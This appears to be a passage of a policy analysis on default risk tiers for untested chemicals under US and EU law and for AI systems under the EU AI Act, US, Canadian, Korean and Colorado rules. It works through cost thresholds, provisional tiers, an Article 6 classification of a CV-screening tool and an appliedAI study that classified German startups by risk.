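Because the GHS leaves testing to national law, what happens to an untested chemical depends largely on the country. The United States has tried two approaches, and the EU has tried a third.

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 let about 62,000 chemicals already in use stay on the market without requiring tests, though companies and universities had studied some of them. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could order tests only after finding that a chemical might present an unreasonable risk, or that companies made it in large quantities and many people or much of the environment were exposed. The agency often needed evidence of danger before it could require tests, and it had to issue a formal rule each time. By 2005 it had required tests for fewer than 200 of the 62,000, according to the Government Accountability Office, which audits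 federal agencies for Congress.

The EPA gave new chemicals slightly more attention. A company had to notify the agency 90 days before starting production but did not have to test the chemical first. If the agency did nothing within that time, production could begin. According to the same audit, only about 15% of notices included health or safety test data. The EPA filled the gaps mainly by comparing new chemicals with similar ones, and it had to justify any restriction within the deadline.

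A 2016 amendment changed the default for new chemicals by requiring the EPA to make a finding on each one before production starts. If the EPA finds that the chemical is not likely to present an unreasonable risk, the company may go ahead. If the EPA has too little information to judge, it must issue an order that bans or restricts the chemical until it has enough. The EPA may lose its fee if it misses the deadline, but the company no longer gets permission to start as a result.

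This is closer to the treatment of new medical devices, although there is still no standard set of tests. The EPA may base its finding on computer models and data on related chemicals, so a chemical can pass without new experiments.

The amendment did less for chemicals already on sale. It made tests easier for the EPA to order and required the agency to have at least 20 evaluations of high-priority chemicals under way by the end of 2019, each to take about three years. American companies actively use roughly 42,000 chemicals. At 20 every three years, evaluating them all would take about 6,300 years. Most will never need a full evaluation, but the calculation shows how long an existing chemical can stay on the market by default.

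The EU adopted the rule "no data, no market" in its 2007 chemicals regulation, REACH. A company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it, with a file of safety data, before selling it. More data are required at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes. REACH covers existing chemicals as well as new ones, but companies that signed up early could keep selling existing chemicals without registration until a deadline in 2010, 2013 or 2018, depending mainly on the tonnage. This worked like a provisional tier, because permission to sell without a full file lapsed on a known date.

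| Law | Existing chemical without data | New chemical without data |
|---|---|---|
| US law of 1976 | Stays on sale, and the EPA needs grounds to order tests | May go into production unless the EPA acts within 90 days |
| US law since 2016 | Stays on sale while the EPA works through its priorities | Needs a finding first, and faces a ban or restrictions if data are insufficient |
| EU law since 2007 | May not be sold after the deadline without a registration | May not be sold without a registration |

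The EU rows apply from one tonne a year, and most polymers are exempt from registration.

By the final deadline in 2018, companies had registered more than 21,000 substances. On paper this was a large improvement on the American record, but many of the files were incomplete. ECHA examined 286 files closely in 2018 and found that 211 (74%) lacked important safety information. The agency chose many of those files because it suspected gaps, so the figure overstates the problem across all registrations. A broader German government review of chemicals made in the largest quantities found shortfalls in about a third of cases. Even that is a high failure rate for a rule meant to keep chemicals without data off the market.

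The main weakness was the entry check. In the early years, ECHA's software mostly checked that a company had filled in each required field, and the company could fill a field with an argument that the test was unnecessary. Staff assessed these arguments later, and only for a sample of files. The law originally required them to check at least 5% of the files in each tonnage band, and the EU raised this to 20% in 2020. A company whose file failed usually got a deadline for supplying the missing data and could keep selling in the meantime. ClientEarth, an environmental law group, has campaigned to make "no data, no market" a reality.

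If the information is inadequate to decide on a hazard class, REACH requires the company to state and justify what it did as a result, according to the legal text on reachonline.eu. But this only helps if somebody reads the justification and can act on it.

### From bisphenol A to bisphenol S

When tested chemicals carry warnings and untested ones do not, a manufacturer can remove a warning by switching to a less-studied substance. The best-known example is the replacement of bisphenol A (BPA), which manufacturers used in hard plastics, food can linings and the coating on till receipts.

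BPA is one of the most thoroughly studied industrial chemicals, and evidence of its harm gradually accumulated. In 2016 the EU classified it as a presumed human reproductive toxicant (Category 1B), and from January 2020 it restricted BPA in the heat-sensitive paper used for receipts. Many paper makers replaced it with bisphenol S (BPS), a close chemical relative that worked in the same way but did not have that classification. An ECHA survey found that the use of BPS in such paper roughly doubled in 2019.

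In 2015 the researchers Rochester and Bolden had already reviewed 32 studies of BPS and another substitute, bisphenol F. They concluded that both interfered with hormones in ways similar to BPA, with a potency of the same order of magnitude. Most of the studies used cells in a dish, which provide weaker evidence than studies of living animals. By the end of 2023, however, the EU had placed BPS in Category 1B as well.

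For several years, BPS lacked this warning because of the state of the evidence, not because its hazard was low. The people who handled receipts may have gained little from the switch. The average potency of BPS in the laboratory studies was somewhat lower than that of BPA, so the case doesn't show that BPS is worse. It also doesn't show how often such substitutions go wrong, because critics tend to remember the ones that did.

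BPS does show a limit of "no data, no market". Companies had registered it under REACH and data existed, but not enough to settle whether it harmed reproduction, so regulators had to ask for more. A rule that requires only that a file exist can let through a chemical whose most important hazard is still unknown.

### The incentive not to test

Critics of a lenient default usually argue that it makes ignorance profitable. Suppose a company sells an untested chemical. A test would cost €200,000, the company thinks there is a 30% chance that it would reveal a hazard, and a warning label would cost €1 million in lost sales.

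If untested chemicals carry no label, the company loses nothing by leaving the chemical untested. Testing has an expected cost of €500,000 (€200,000 + 0.3 × €1 million), and a good result brings no reward because the chemical already had no label.

If untested chemicals had to carry the warning, leaving it untested would cost the full €1 million and testing would still cost €500,000 on average. The company would now choose to test. In general, testing pays under a strict default if

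C < (1 − p) × L

where C is the cost of the test, p is the probability that it reveals a hazard and L is the cost of the label. Under a lenient default it never pays on these terms.

Real companies have other reasons to test. Customers may ask for data, and a company that injures people may have to compensate them. These pressures are probably weakest for slow harms like cancer, where a victim can rarely trace the illness to one product. Companies sent in little test data with their notices under the 1976 law, which suggests that such pressures were not enough.

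The standard reply is that nobody can afford to test everything. If a basic set of tests cost $100,000 per chemical, testing the original 62,000 would cost $6.2 billion. A long-term cancer study for each, at an assumed $2 million, would add $124 billion. Testing also harms animals, and the GHS discourages animal tests to confirm toxicity as low as Category 5 unless the results are likely to matter directly for human health.

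A strict default would not produce all of those tests anyway. If the label would cost the maker of a small product only €150,000, the maker would accept it instead of spending €200,000 on a test. Many harmless chemicals would then carry warnings, which buyers might learn to ignore. Some makers would withdraw useful products.

The reply is a good argument against testing every substance, but it does not justify a blank label. It costs very little to print a statement that nobody has tested whether a product causes cancer, and the GHS already uses a similar statement for mixtures. The statement would lose much of its effect if most products carried it. Regulators can also focus testing on certain substances, as REACH does by requiring more data at higher tonnages. Tonnage is a crude guide to harm, because a small quantity of a very toxic substance can do more harm than a large quantity of a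 mild one, but companies already know their tonnages and inspectors can check them.

Another option is to apply the strict default only where an inexpensive check finds a warning sign. The GHS does this for eye damage. Strong acids and alkalis tend to injure eyes, especially if they resist neutralisation, a property called acid or alkaline reserve. A substance with a pH of 2 or below, or 11.5 or above, goes into Category 1 for serious eye damage if there are no data on its reserve and no better evidence. Even if data show a low reserve, the maker needs other convincing evidence, such as a suitable laboratory test, to justify a lower category. Measuring pH costs almost nothing, and most substances do not trigger the rule.

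Chemical similarity could be a warning sign of slower harms. The GHS already lets classifiers reason from one substance to a close relative. For eye damage, it normally requires several harmless relatives, and no harmful ones, before similarity can support a finding of no hazard. A regulator could go further and presume that a close substitute has the same hazards as the chemical it replaces until the maker shows otherwise. Under such a rule, BPS would have started in the same category as BPA, and its makers would have had to pay for the studies needed to move it down. However, substitutes that really are safer would carry an undeserved warning until their makers had finished testing them.

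## Choosing a default tier for AI systems

US medical device law starts new products in the strictest tier, while chemical law mostly leaves untested substances without a tier. AI rules tend to mix the two approaches by listing certain uses as risky, treating those strictly and leaving most other uses alone. How well such rules work depends largely on how they handle dangerous uses that nobody thought to list.

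### Defaults in five sets of rules

The EU AI Act uses a closed list to decide which systems are high-risk. A use that neither appears in Annex III nor falls under EU product-safety law is not classed as high-risk, however dangerous it may be. For example, the high-risk duties don't apply to a tool that ranks would-be tenants by the tone of their messages to a landlord, because Annex III includes credit scoring and decisions on public benefits but not the choice of tenants. The European Commission can add uses, but only in areas that Annex III already names. Gasiola and colleagues note that a new use must also pose at least as much risk as those already listed. A system with a listed use is high-risk by default unless its provider claims the Article 6(3) exemption.

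The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (July 2026) narrowed the product-safety route into the high-risk tier. A product's AI no longer enters the tier by this route if the product needs outside certification only because of a risk such as radio interference.

US federal agencies follow memorandum M-25-21, which the Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. The White House's *AI Memo Fact Sheet* (2025) describes a single category, "high-impact AI", that calls for extra care. According to Akin Gump's *OMB Issues Memorandum on Accelerating Federal Use of AI*, a use is high-impact if the AI's output "serves as a principal basis" for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. The compliance-software company FairNow explains that the memo also lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact unless an official determines otherwise. The list saves time on obvious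 cases, but unlisted uses can still meet the definition. Agencies must identify their AI uses and make an initial determination about them, according to the news site MeriTalk. AGORA's *Memo 25-21*, an entry in a database of AI laws, notes that the memo applies mainly to government, so a private landlord, for example, could ignore it.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, classifies systems with a questionnaire rather than a list of risky uses. A federal department must complete this questionnaire, called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, before it puts an automated decision system into use. The answers earn points, and the total places the system in one of four levels. Strong safeguards take 15% off the score, which can move a system near a boundary down a level. In principle no system runs unassessed, so the directive hardly needs a default tier, though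 a government can arrange this more easily for its own software than for other people's.

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. The act names areas, such as health care and hiring, in which AI may be "high-impact". A company must check in advance whether its system qualifies, and can ask the Ministry of Science and ICT if it is unsure. Under the draft decree of November 2025, the ministry would consider the area of use, the severity of the risk and the threat to fundamental rights, and answer within 30 days, The Asia Business Daily reported. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *S Korea draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash* (2025) reports that civil society groups called the regulation "virtually non-existent", partly because the high-impact category was so narrow, while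 industry complained that it would hurt competitiveness.

Colorado has abandoned risk tiers. In May 2026 it replaced its 2024 law on "high-risk" AI, which had never taken effect. The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), applies to automated tools that "materially influence" a consequential decision about a person in one of seven domains, including jobs, lending and housing. It would cover the tenant-ranking tool if the landlord relied on the ranking. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the law applies to decisions from 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, objects in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* that the law exempts many industries likely to use such tools and gives individuals no right to sue.

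| Rules | Who must comply | Listed use | Unlisted use | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Companies and public bodies | High-risk unless exempt | Not high-risk | In force, but high-risk duties start in December 2027 |
| M-25-21 | US federal agencies | High-impact unless an official finds otherwise | Agency applies the definition | Issued in April 2025 |
| Canada's directive | Canadian federal departments | No list | Questionnaire sets the level | In force since 2019 |
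| AI Basic Act | Companies in South Korea | Company judges, and may ask the ministry | Not high-impact unless a decree adds the area | In force since January 2026 |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Developers and users of covered tools | Covered if the tool materially influences the decision | Not covered | Applies from January 2027 |

### When a strict default costs less

Someone writing a new rule can compare the cost of the two possible mistakes. Let Co be the cost of overclassifying a harmless system, such as needless paperwork and a late launch. Let Cu be the cost of underclassifying a dangerous one, meaning the harm that the missing duties would have prevented. If p is the probability that an unassessed system belongs in the high tier, the expected costs are:

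- (1 − p) × Co if the default is high-risk
- p × Cu if the default is low-risk

The strict default is cheaper when (1 − p) × Co is less than p × Cu, which rearranges to:

p > Co / (Co + Cu)

This is a simplified version of the trade-off that Gasiola and colleagues find in the AI Act, where legislators weigh how much regulation reduces risk against what it costs companies and regulators.

Suppose the cost of overclassification, Co, is €250,000. If the cost of underclassification, Cu, is €2.5 million, the threshold is 250,000 / 2,750,000, or about 9%. If Cu is €500,000, the threshold is 33%. One measured share of high-risk firms, which the next section examines, is 25%, which can justify the strict default in the first case and the lenient default in the second. At 25%, the strict default is cheaper whenever Cu exceeds €750,000, three times Co.

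The 25% figure is only a rough guide to p. A firm with one CV-sorting tool and nine harmless programs counts as high-risk, even though only a tenth of its systems are. Small samples add more doubt, since if 5 of 20 sampled systems were high-risk, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 9% to 49%. Gasiola and colleagues point out that a cautious assessor can use the upper end of such a range and a permissive one the lower end.

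A good list of uses reduces the harm from both underclassification and overclassification, because it separates systems that are likely to be high-risk from those that are not. Suppose 25 of 100 unassessed systems are high-risk, and the regulator lists uses that cover 20 systems, 16 of them high-risk. The other 80 systems then include the remaining 9 high-risk ones.

| Default | Total cost if Cu is €2.5 million | Total cost if Cu is €500,000 |
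|---|---|---|
| All low-risk | €62.5 million | €12.5 million |
| All high-risk | €18.75 million | €18.75 million |
| Listed uses high-risk, others low-risk | €23.5 million | €5.5 million |

With the lower Cu, the list does much better than either blanket default, but with the higher Cu it does worse than treating everything as high-risk. This is because an unlisted system still has an 11% chance of being dangerous, which is above the 9% threshold. A closed list like the EU's is a good choice only if it misses few dangerous uses or the ones it misses do fairly little damage.

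### Why the cost of underclassification is hard to know

A company can estimate Co, the loss from overclassifying a system, from its lawyers' invoices and sales forecasts, though it may exaggerate the figure. The harm included in Cu, the loss from underclassifying a system, falls mostly on people outside the company, who may never learn that the system affected a decision about them. An underclassified system is also not subject to the logging and monitoring duties that would help measure its harms.

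Even harm that somebody notices can be hard to value in money. Gasiola and colleagues report that the Commission, in its impact assessment for the AI Act, considered it impossible to do this for effects on fundamental rights. Courts sometimes set a figure anyway. In *Bindl v Commission*, an EU court awarded €400 to a person whose data the Commission had unlawfully transferred abroad. At €400 a person, Cu is €500,000 if the system wrongs 1,250 people and €2.5 million if it wrongs 6,250. A widely used hiring tool could wrong either number of people. But the award is a poor guide to what an unfairly rejected applicant has lost.

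Rare disasters can make the average harm much higher than the harm a typical system causes. Suppose 99 in 100 underclassified systems each cause €100,000 of preventable harm and the hundredth causes €240 million. The average is about €2.5 million, but a study of 50 such systems would have a 60% chance of missing the disaster. The estimated Cu would then be €100,000, which would raise the threshold to 71%.

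The effect of the duties is also uncertain. If a system does €5 million of harm, Cu is €2.5 million if the duties would have prevented half of it and €500,000 if they would have prevented a tenth. Nobody can measure this effect for the AI Act's high-risk duties because they do not yet apply. Instead of estimating Cu, a rule-maker may do better to ask whether it plausibly exceeds the break-even figure, here €750,000. It probably does for a tool that screens thousands of job applicants, but almost certainly doesn't for one that sorts a company's holiday photos.

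### Provisional tiers

A default can also be provisional. An unassessed system is then assigned a tier for a limited time, and the rule specifies what happens if nobody has confirmed that tier by the deadline. The provider has a reason to finish the assessment if the system would otherwise move to the high tier, but a reason to stall if it would drop to the low one. The EU's registration deadlines for existing chemicals put the pressure to act on companies, while the American 90-day review of new chemicals, before 2016, put it on the regulator.

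A short period of leniency can cost little. Suppose the €2.5 million of harm from an underclassified system builds up evenly over two years. Six months in a low provisional tier would cause €625,000 of harm, which is below the €750,000 break-even figure. The harm is limited to this amount only if the assessments are finished and correct by the deadline. The rule should also tie the deadline to the provider and the intended purpose, since a deadline tied to the software version would restart with every update.

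Companies must also believe the deadline will hold. EU legislators have postponed the high-risk duties once, and Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the delay mostly gave Brussels more time. Colorado repealed its 2024 law before it took effect. In both places, companies that delayed preparing probably saved money, and they may well wait again.

Colorado's new law creates something like a provisional tier after a violation has occurred. Until 2030, the attorney general must normally notify a company of a correctable violation, and can sue only if the company fails to fix it within 60 days. Companies that violate the law knowingly or repeatedly lose this protection. A company that wrongly thought its tool was outside the law therefore gets 60 days to comply without penalty. But that period starts only when the attorney general notices the tool and notifies the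 company, which can carry on as before until then.

### A light duty for every system

Another option is to place a light duty on everyone, whatever the tier of their system. The AI Act already has one such duty, which requires providers and deployers (those who use an AI system in their work) to take measures to support AI literacy among their staff. The European Union softened it in July 2026, and under the current text companies need not guarantee any particular level of literacy. Training may make staff more likely to recognise a high-risk use, but regulators do not learn from it that the system exists.

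A short entry in a public register would be more useful. The provider would state the system's intended purpose, whom it affects and why it belongs in its tier. If an entry cost €2,000 in staff time, registering 100 systems would cost €200,000. Even with Cu at €500,000, the register would pay for itself if it led someone to correct the tier of just one underclassified system. M-25-21 applies a similar idea inside government, since agencies must identify their AI uses before they can sort them.

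A provider who has never heard of the law will not comply with a registration duty either. Regulators could also end up with thousands of entries that nobody reads, much as the European Chemicals Agency accepted registration files with large gaps. The duty is worth having mainly if customers, journalists and rival companies can search the register and report entries that look wrong.

### Rulings on request

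A provider that is unsure of its system's tier may prefer to ask the ministry. South Korea also offers this service to foreign companies. Those above a certain size must appoint a local representative, who handles requests for confirmation, according to the Korean law firm Shin & Kim. *New sweeping AI law leaves tech industry unsure, unprepared* (2025) reports doubts about the number of AI experts in Korea and the standards behind the ministry's rulings. It also cites a survey of 101 Korean AI startups in which only 2% were preparing concrete plans for the law. Companies that haven't studied the law are unlikely to ask for a ruling, so the service mostly helps careful ones.

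Answering requests also takes staff. If each request needed three days of an expert's time, 2,000 requests a year would occupy about 27 full-time people. Colorado's legislature budgeted for 0.4 of an extra post to carry out its new law in the first financial year. At three days per request, that person could answer about 29 requests a year if they did no other work.

A rule should state which tier a system falls into if the regulator misses its deadline for classifying it. If the default is low-risk, the regulator has a strong reason to answer on time, but a backlog lets dangerous systems into the low tier, and companies might time their requests to exploit the backlog. If the default is high-risk, harmless products wait while the regulator has little reason to hurry.

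If the regulator does not respond within, say, 30 days, a reasonable compromise is to let the provider treat the system as low-risk. The regulator could still move the system to a higher tier later, with notice, but could not penalize the provider for the time in between. This protection should cover only the facts that the provider disclosed, so a misleading description or a new use would end it. If the regulator published its rulings, with trade secrets removed, other providers could rely on them, as device makers rely on the device types that the FDA creates.

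### The case for a lenient default

The best argument for a lenient default is that most AI is harmless. If only 2% of 1,000 unassessed systems were high-risk, a strict default would impose €245 million of needless costs to avoid €50 million of harm, even with Cu at €2.5 million. Broad legal definitions make such a low share plausible. Colorado's legislators had to exclude calculators, spell-checkers and spam filters by name from their definition of automated decision-making technology. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the American technology think tank ITIF, criticises the Korean law for broad definitions that "sweep in ordinary tools".

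Small firms would suffer most, because much of the cost of compliance is the same whatever a company's size. A bill of €250,000 is 0.25% of revenue for a company with sales of €100 million, but half of revenue for one with sales of €500,000. Some small companies would drop their products, and others would never start, so statistics would not count the products they would have made.

Firm size is a poor basis for exemptions, because five people can sell a hiring tool that screens a million applicants. California deals with this fairly well. Its rules on automated decisions, also due to apply from January 2027, exclude a company only if it falls below three thresholds (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). These include revenue of about $28 million and handling the personal information of 100,000 consumers or households, so a tiny firm with a lot of data is still covered. Colorado has no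 such exclusion, even for nonprofits.

### The case for a strict default

The best argument for a strict default is that it gives providers a reason to share information with the regulator. A provider knows what its system is for and how it performed in tests, while the regulator may not know that the system exists.

Setting the default tier high makes classification mistakes easier to find. Providers will complain if a harmless product is placed in the high tier, and they can usually bring evidence, so regulators tend to learn of overclassification without looking for it. Underclassification stays hidden until someone looks for it or gets hurt, because a provider with a dangerous product in the low tier has a strong incentive to keep quiet.

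Colorado's draft rules are a practical test of this argument. The law covers a tool only if its output influenced the decision, and usually only the company that made the decision can show whether it did. According to the law firm Seyfarth, the state's August 2026 draft therefore included a presumption of influence and could require companies to keep evidence of a human's independent judgement. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, describes the October version. Regulators would presume influence if the output concerned the person, the decision-maker reviewed it and the decision matched it. A company could rebut this by showing, for example, that the reviewer had independently examined substantial information.

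Crenshaw objects that the presumption confuses correlation with causation and penalises accurate tools. The objection has some merit. If a tool and a human each judge 90% of applicants correctly, and their errors are independent, they will agree on 82% of yes-or-no decisions without either influencing the other. The presumption would cover all of those decisions in which the human had also looked at the output. But the attorney general could rarely prove influence without the company's own records. The presumption therefore seems fair if an ordinary note made at the time of the decision is enough to rebut it, but not if rebuttal takes a lawyer and a week of work.

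The cost of rebuttal matters in the same way for any strict default, because Co is partly under the rule-maker's control. If the provider of a harmless system could leave the high tier quickly by spending €30,000 on evidence, Co would fall from €250,000 to about €30,000. With Cu at €500,000, the threshold would drop from 33% to under 6%, and a 25% share of high-risk systems would justify the strict default. Regulators can also lower Cu by finding underclassified systems before they do much harm, which strengthens the case for a lenient default. An agency with good inspectors and a slow review process should therefore lean towards a lenient default, while one that can review evidence quickly but cannot search the market should lean towards a strict one. Some developers of general-purpose AI models already apply a strict default to themselves, and treat a new model as dangerous until they have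 ruled that out.

For AI that companies sell without prior approval, M-25-21 looks like a better model than the EU's closed list. A strict presumption for listed uses would be tolerable because p is high for them, and an open definition would still cover the tenant-ranking tool. Providers would have less certainty, though rulings on request could help. The memo lets an official at the agency that wants to use the AI declare a listed use harmless. That rule should not be copied unchanged, because a private provider would have an even stronger interest in declaring its own product harmless. The provider should at least have to file its reasons before launch, where someone outside the company can read them.

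## Assigning a tier under the EU AI Act, and how often it goes wrong

Under the EU AI Act, the provider normally determines its own system's tier by following Article 6. The procedure is short, but it refers to about 20 other EU laws and uses terms whose meaning is unsettled. There is little evidence yet of how often providers choose the wrong tier, although several studies show where people struggle.

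The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, interpret the article and give examples of systems that are and are not high-risk. They still appear to be a draft. According to the privacy-software company Secure Privacy, the Commission took comments until 23 July and planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out that the guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act, but that national authorities will probably follow them.

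### Is it an AI system?

The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. Because the system must infer, a program that only applies rules written by people falls outside the definition.

Suppose a company trains a CV-screening tool on past hiring decisions and sells it to employers. The tool uses each CV to score the applicant out of 100 for a particular vacancy, then ranks the applicants. It is an AI system because it learned from examples how to score people. A filter that only applies a recruiter's written rule, such as rejecting everyone without a driving licence, is not an AI system.

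It is harder to tell whether simple statistical tools count as AI. The Commission issued guidelines on the definition of an AI system in February 2025, and *Self-Service or Not?* (Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner, 2025) found them helpful but incomplete. The guidelines confirm that machine learning counts as AI. They also exclude some systems because of their "limited capacity" to analyse patterns and adjust their output, but don't explain how limited that capacity has to be.

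### The product-safety route

The next question is whether the system is a product covered by one of the EU safety laws listed in the Act's Annex I, or a safety component of such a product. Such a system is high-risk if that law requires a third-party conformity assessment, meaning a check by an outside body. The CV tool is neither, because no product-safety law covers ordinary recruitment software.

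A lift might contain two AI programs, one that stops the doors from closing on people and one that predicts demand and sends empty cars to busy floors. Both are parts of a regulated product, but they may not both be safety components.

The July 2026 amendments, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), changed how to decide this. A safety component is still a part that fulfils a safety function, or one whose failure endangers the health and safety of persons or property. The amendments add three rules:

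1. A part fulfils a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety.
2. AI used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control is not a safety component.
3. AI whose failure would endanger health and safety is a safety component anyway.

The door program is a safety component because of its purpose. If a fault in the demand program can only keep people waiting, that program is not a safety component. If it also controlled the car's speed, a fault could injure someone, and the third rule would make it a safety component even though its purpose was efficiency.

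The provider determines the intended purpose, so it has some room to word that purpose in its own favour. The third rule limits that room, but it requires the provider to work out what happens when the program fails. The definition also includes danger to property, while the third rule mentions only health and safety. An efficiency program that could wreck a machine without hurting anybody therefore seems to fall outside that rule, though a court might disagree.

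The requirement for an outside assessment is also confusing. Some product laws require one but let manufacturers certify their own products if they follow harmonised standards (technical standards recognised under EU law). The amended Act keeps this option for products that contain high-risk AI. A system can therefore be high-risk by this route even if no outside body ever examines the product. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) notes that the assessment test is broad under the draft guidelines, which cover more products than many businesses had assumed.

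The amendments moved machinery to a part of Annex I where most duties come from each sector's own law. An AI safety component in a machine is still classified under Article 6, but the Commission must write the matching requirements into machinery law so that they apply by 2 August 2028.

### Listed uses and the exemption

A system that is not high-risk by the product route may still be high-risk because of its use. Annex III covers eight areas, including education, employment and law enforcement. Its recruitment entry includes systems intended to analyse and filter job applications or to evaluate candidates, so it covers the CV tool.

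The provider can then consider the Article 6(3) exemption. It is available only if the system poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, which includes not materially influencing the outcome of decisions. The system must also be intended for at least one of these tasks:

- performing a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents into categories
- improving the result of something a person has already done, such as polishing a finished letter
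- detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- preparing for an assessment, for example by translating the documents

Finally, a system that profiles people does not qualify for the exemption, whichever of the four tasks it performs. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone, for instance by predicting their performance at work, reliability or behaviour.

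The CV tool is high-risk under the profiling rule, because a score that predicts how well somebody would do a job is an evaluation of that person. Even without that rule, its maker would have a weak case for calling the scoring mere preparation for a recruiter's decision. If 400 people apply and the recruiter reads only the top 20 CVs, the ranking has in effect rejected the other 380. In ITPro's *European Commission opens public consultation on long-awaited draft for high-risk AI guidelines*, one commentator warns that the profiling rule "matters enormously for HR systems". A provider can save time by checking for profiling before it studies the four tasks.

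A provider that relies on the exemption has to document its reasoning before the system goes on sale, and register the system. Osborne Clarke expects the exemption to be narrower than many providers think. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the draft guidelines also extend the high-risk tier to connected AI systems and agents whose coordinated actions serve a high-risk purpose. If the CV tool's maker split it into three programs, one to extract the text, one to score it and one to invite the best applicants to interview, the text extractor would probably not qualify for the exemption on its own.

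### The fact that decides the CV tool's tier

Several changes to the tool would alter an answer along the way:

| Question | Scoring tool | Change that would reverse the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is it an AI system? | Yes | Recruiters write every rule it applies |
| Is it high-risk by the product route? | No | None that is realistic for hiring software |
| Is its use listed in Annex III? | Yes | The maker sells it to job seekers to improve their own CVs |
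| Does it perform an exempt task? | Probably not | It only converts CVs to a common format |
| Does it profile people? | Yes | It processes the CVs without evaluating the applicants |

The tool's tier depends on whether it evaluates applicants. If the maker removes the score and the tool only converts CVs to a common format, it performs a narrow procedural task and no longer profiles anyone. It would then qualify for the exemption, even if the same recruiters bought it and it used the same language model.

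Some versions between these two are harder to classify, such as one that highlights every CV mentioning a required welding certificate. One lawyer could call this a text search, and another an evaluation of who is suitable. If the tool also moved the highlighted CVs to the top of the list, the second lawyer would have the better argument.

### How many companies make high-risk systems

*Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, by the German non-profit appliedAI Institute for Europe, is the largest attempt to apply the final Act to real products. It classified 628 German AI startups. The institute used a language model with web search to collect 2,451 AI uses from the companies' public descriptions. Five language models classified each use by majority vote, and human reviewers then checked the results. Each startup received the tier of its riskiest use.

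The institute classified 142 startups as high-risk, 147 as having transparency duties only and 270 as low-risk. It could not classify the other 69. The high-risk startups are 25.4% of the 559 it classified. Their share of all 628 would be 22.6% if none of the unclassified startups were high-risk and 33.6% if all of them were.

In its 2021 impact assessment, the Commission had expected only 5% to 15% of AI applications to be high-risk. The institute concludes that this estimate does not apply to German startups. But the Commission's figure is a share of applications and the institute's is a share of companies, which had 3.9 AI uses each on average. If q is the share of uses that are high-risk, n is the number of uses per company and the high-risk uses are spread at random, then:

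share of companies with a high-risk use = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With n at 3.9, this gives:

| High-risk share of uses | High-risk share of companies |
|---|---|
| 5% | 18% |
| about 7% | 25% |
| 15% | 47% |

On these assumptions, the institute's result is what one would expect if about 7% of uses were high-risk, which is near the bottom of the Commission's range. But high-risk uses probably cluster within companies, since a company that makes one hiring tool may well make several. If every use at the 142 companies were high-risk, the share of uses and the share of companies would be about equal. The study is therefore compatible with both the Commission's estimate and a much higher figure. The institute classified every use separately, so a count by use would largely settle the question.

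The difference affects the choice of default tier. If 25% of unassessed systems are high-risk, a strict default is better only when underclassifying a system is more than three times as bad as overclassifying one. If 7% are high-risk, it must be more than about 13 times as bad.

The study probably overstates the high-risk share for other reasons too. The reviewers ignored the Article 6(3) exemption because they lacked guidance, so some of the 142 companies may qualify for it. The institute also finished before the 2026 amendments became law and expected them to change deadlines rather than classifications. The final text changed both, and its changes to classification included narrowing the safety component test and moving machinery. The study may also have missed some high-risk uses, because companies write their websites to attract customers and may leave out details that would reveal such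 uses. Startups built around AI are also a poor guide to large firms that use a few AI tools.

### Testing the classification method

The study's annex compares the labels from the five-model vote with the reviewers' final decisions:

| Reviewers' final label | Models: high-risk | Models: transparency duties | Models: low-risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 142 | 0 | 0 |
| Transparency duties | 6 | 140 | 1 |
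| Low-risk | 49 | 2 | 219 |

The models' labels matched the reviewers' for 501 of the 559 companies, or 89.6%. In 55 of the 58 disagreements, the models had put a company in the high tier and the reviewers removed it. These false positives made up 28% of the models' 197 high-risk labels. The reviewers found no high-risk companies that the models had missed.

That pattern would suit a screening tool well, because a false alarm only leads to a second look, while a miss may leave a dangerous system without safeguards. However, the reviewers were checking the models' own labels, and a label became final when both reviewers accepted it. People often accept a plausible answer they are shown, especially when it comes with a detailed justification, as these did. Some of the 219 agreed low-risk labels could therefore be mistakes that the models and reviewers shared. The institute acknowledges that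 it chose not to use stronger methods because it wanted only an exploratory map. In a better test, lawyers would have classified a sample without seeing the models' answers.

The models wrongly put 55 of the 417 other companies (13%) in the high tier, but this false-alarm rate may make them look worse than they were. Each company took the riskiest label given to any of its uses, so an error rate of under 4% per use would be enough to produce that figure. The models were early-2025 systems, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Current ones would probably do better, but they still couldn't supply facts that a company's website leaves out.

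The 69 unsettled companies are 11% of the total. In 2023, appliedAI tried to classify 106 AI systems used in large companies, based on a draft of the Act, and could not settle 40% of them. The drop from 40% to 11% does not show that the rules have become much clearer, because the earlier study counted systems and the later one counted companies. A company with one plainly high-risk use counted as settled even if its other uses were doubtful, so the share of doubtful uses in the later study could be well above 11%.

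### What practitioners find difficult

Schnitzer and colleagues built a web tool that turns the Act's rules into a series of questions, with definitions and examples to consult. They tested it by having 78 employees of a large industrial company attempt the classification themselves.

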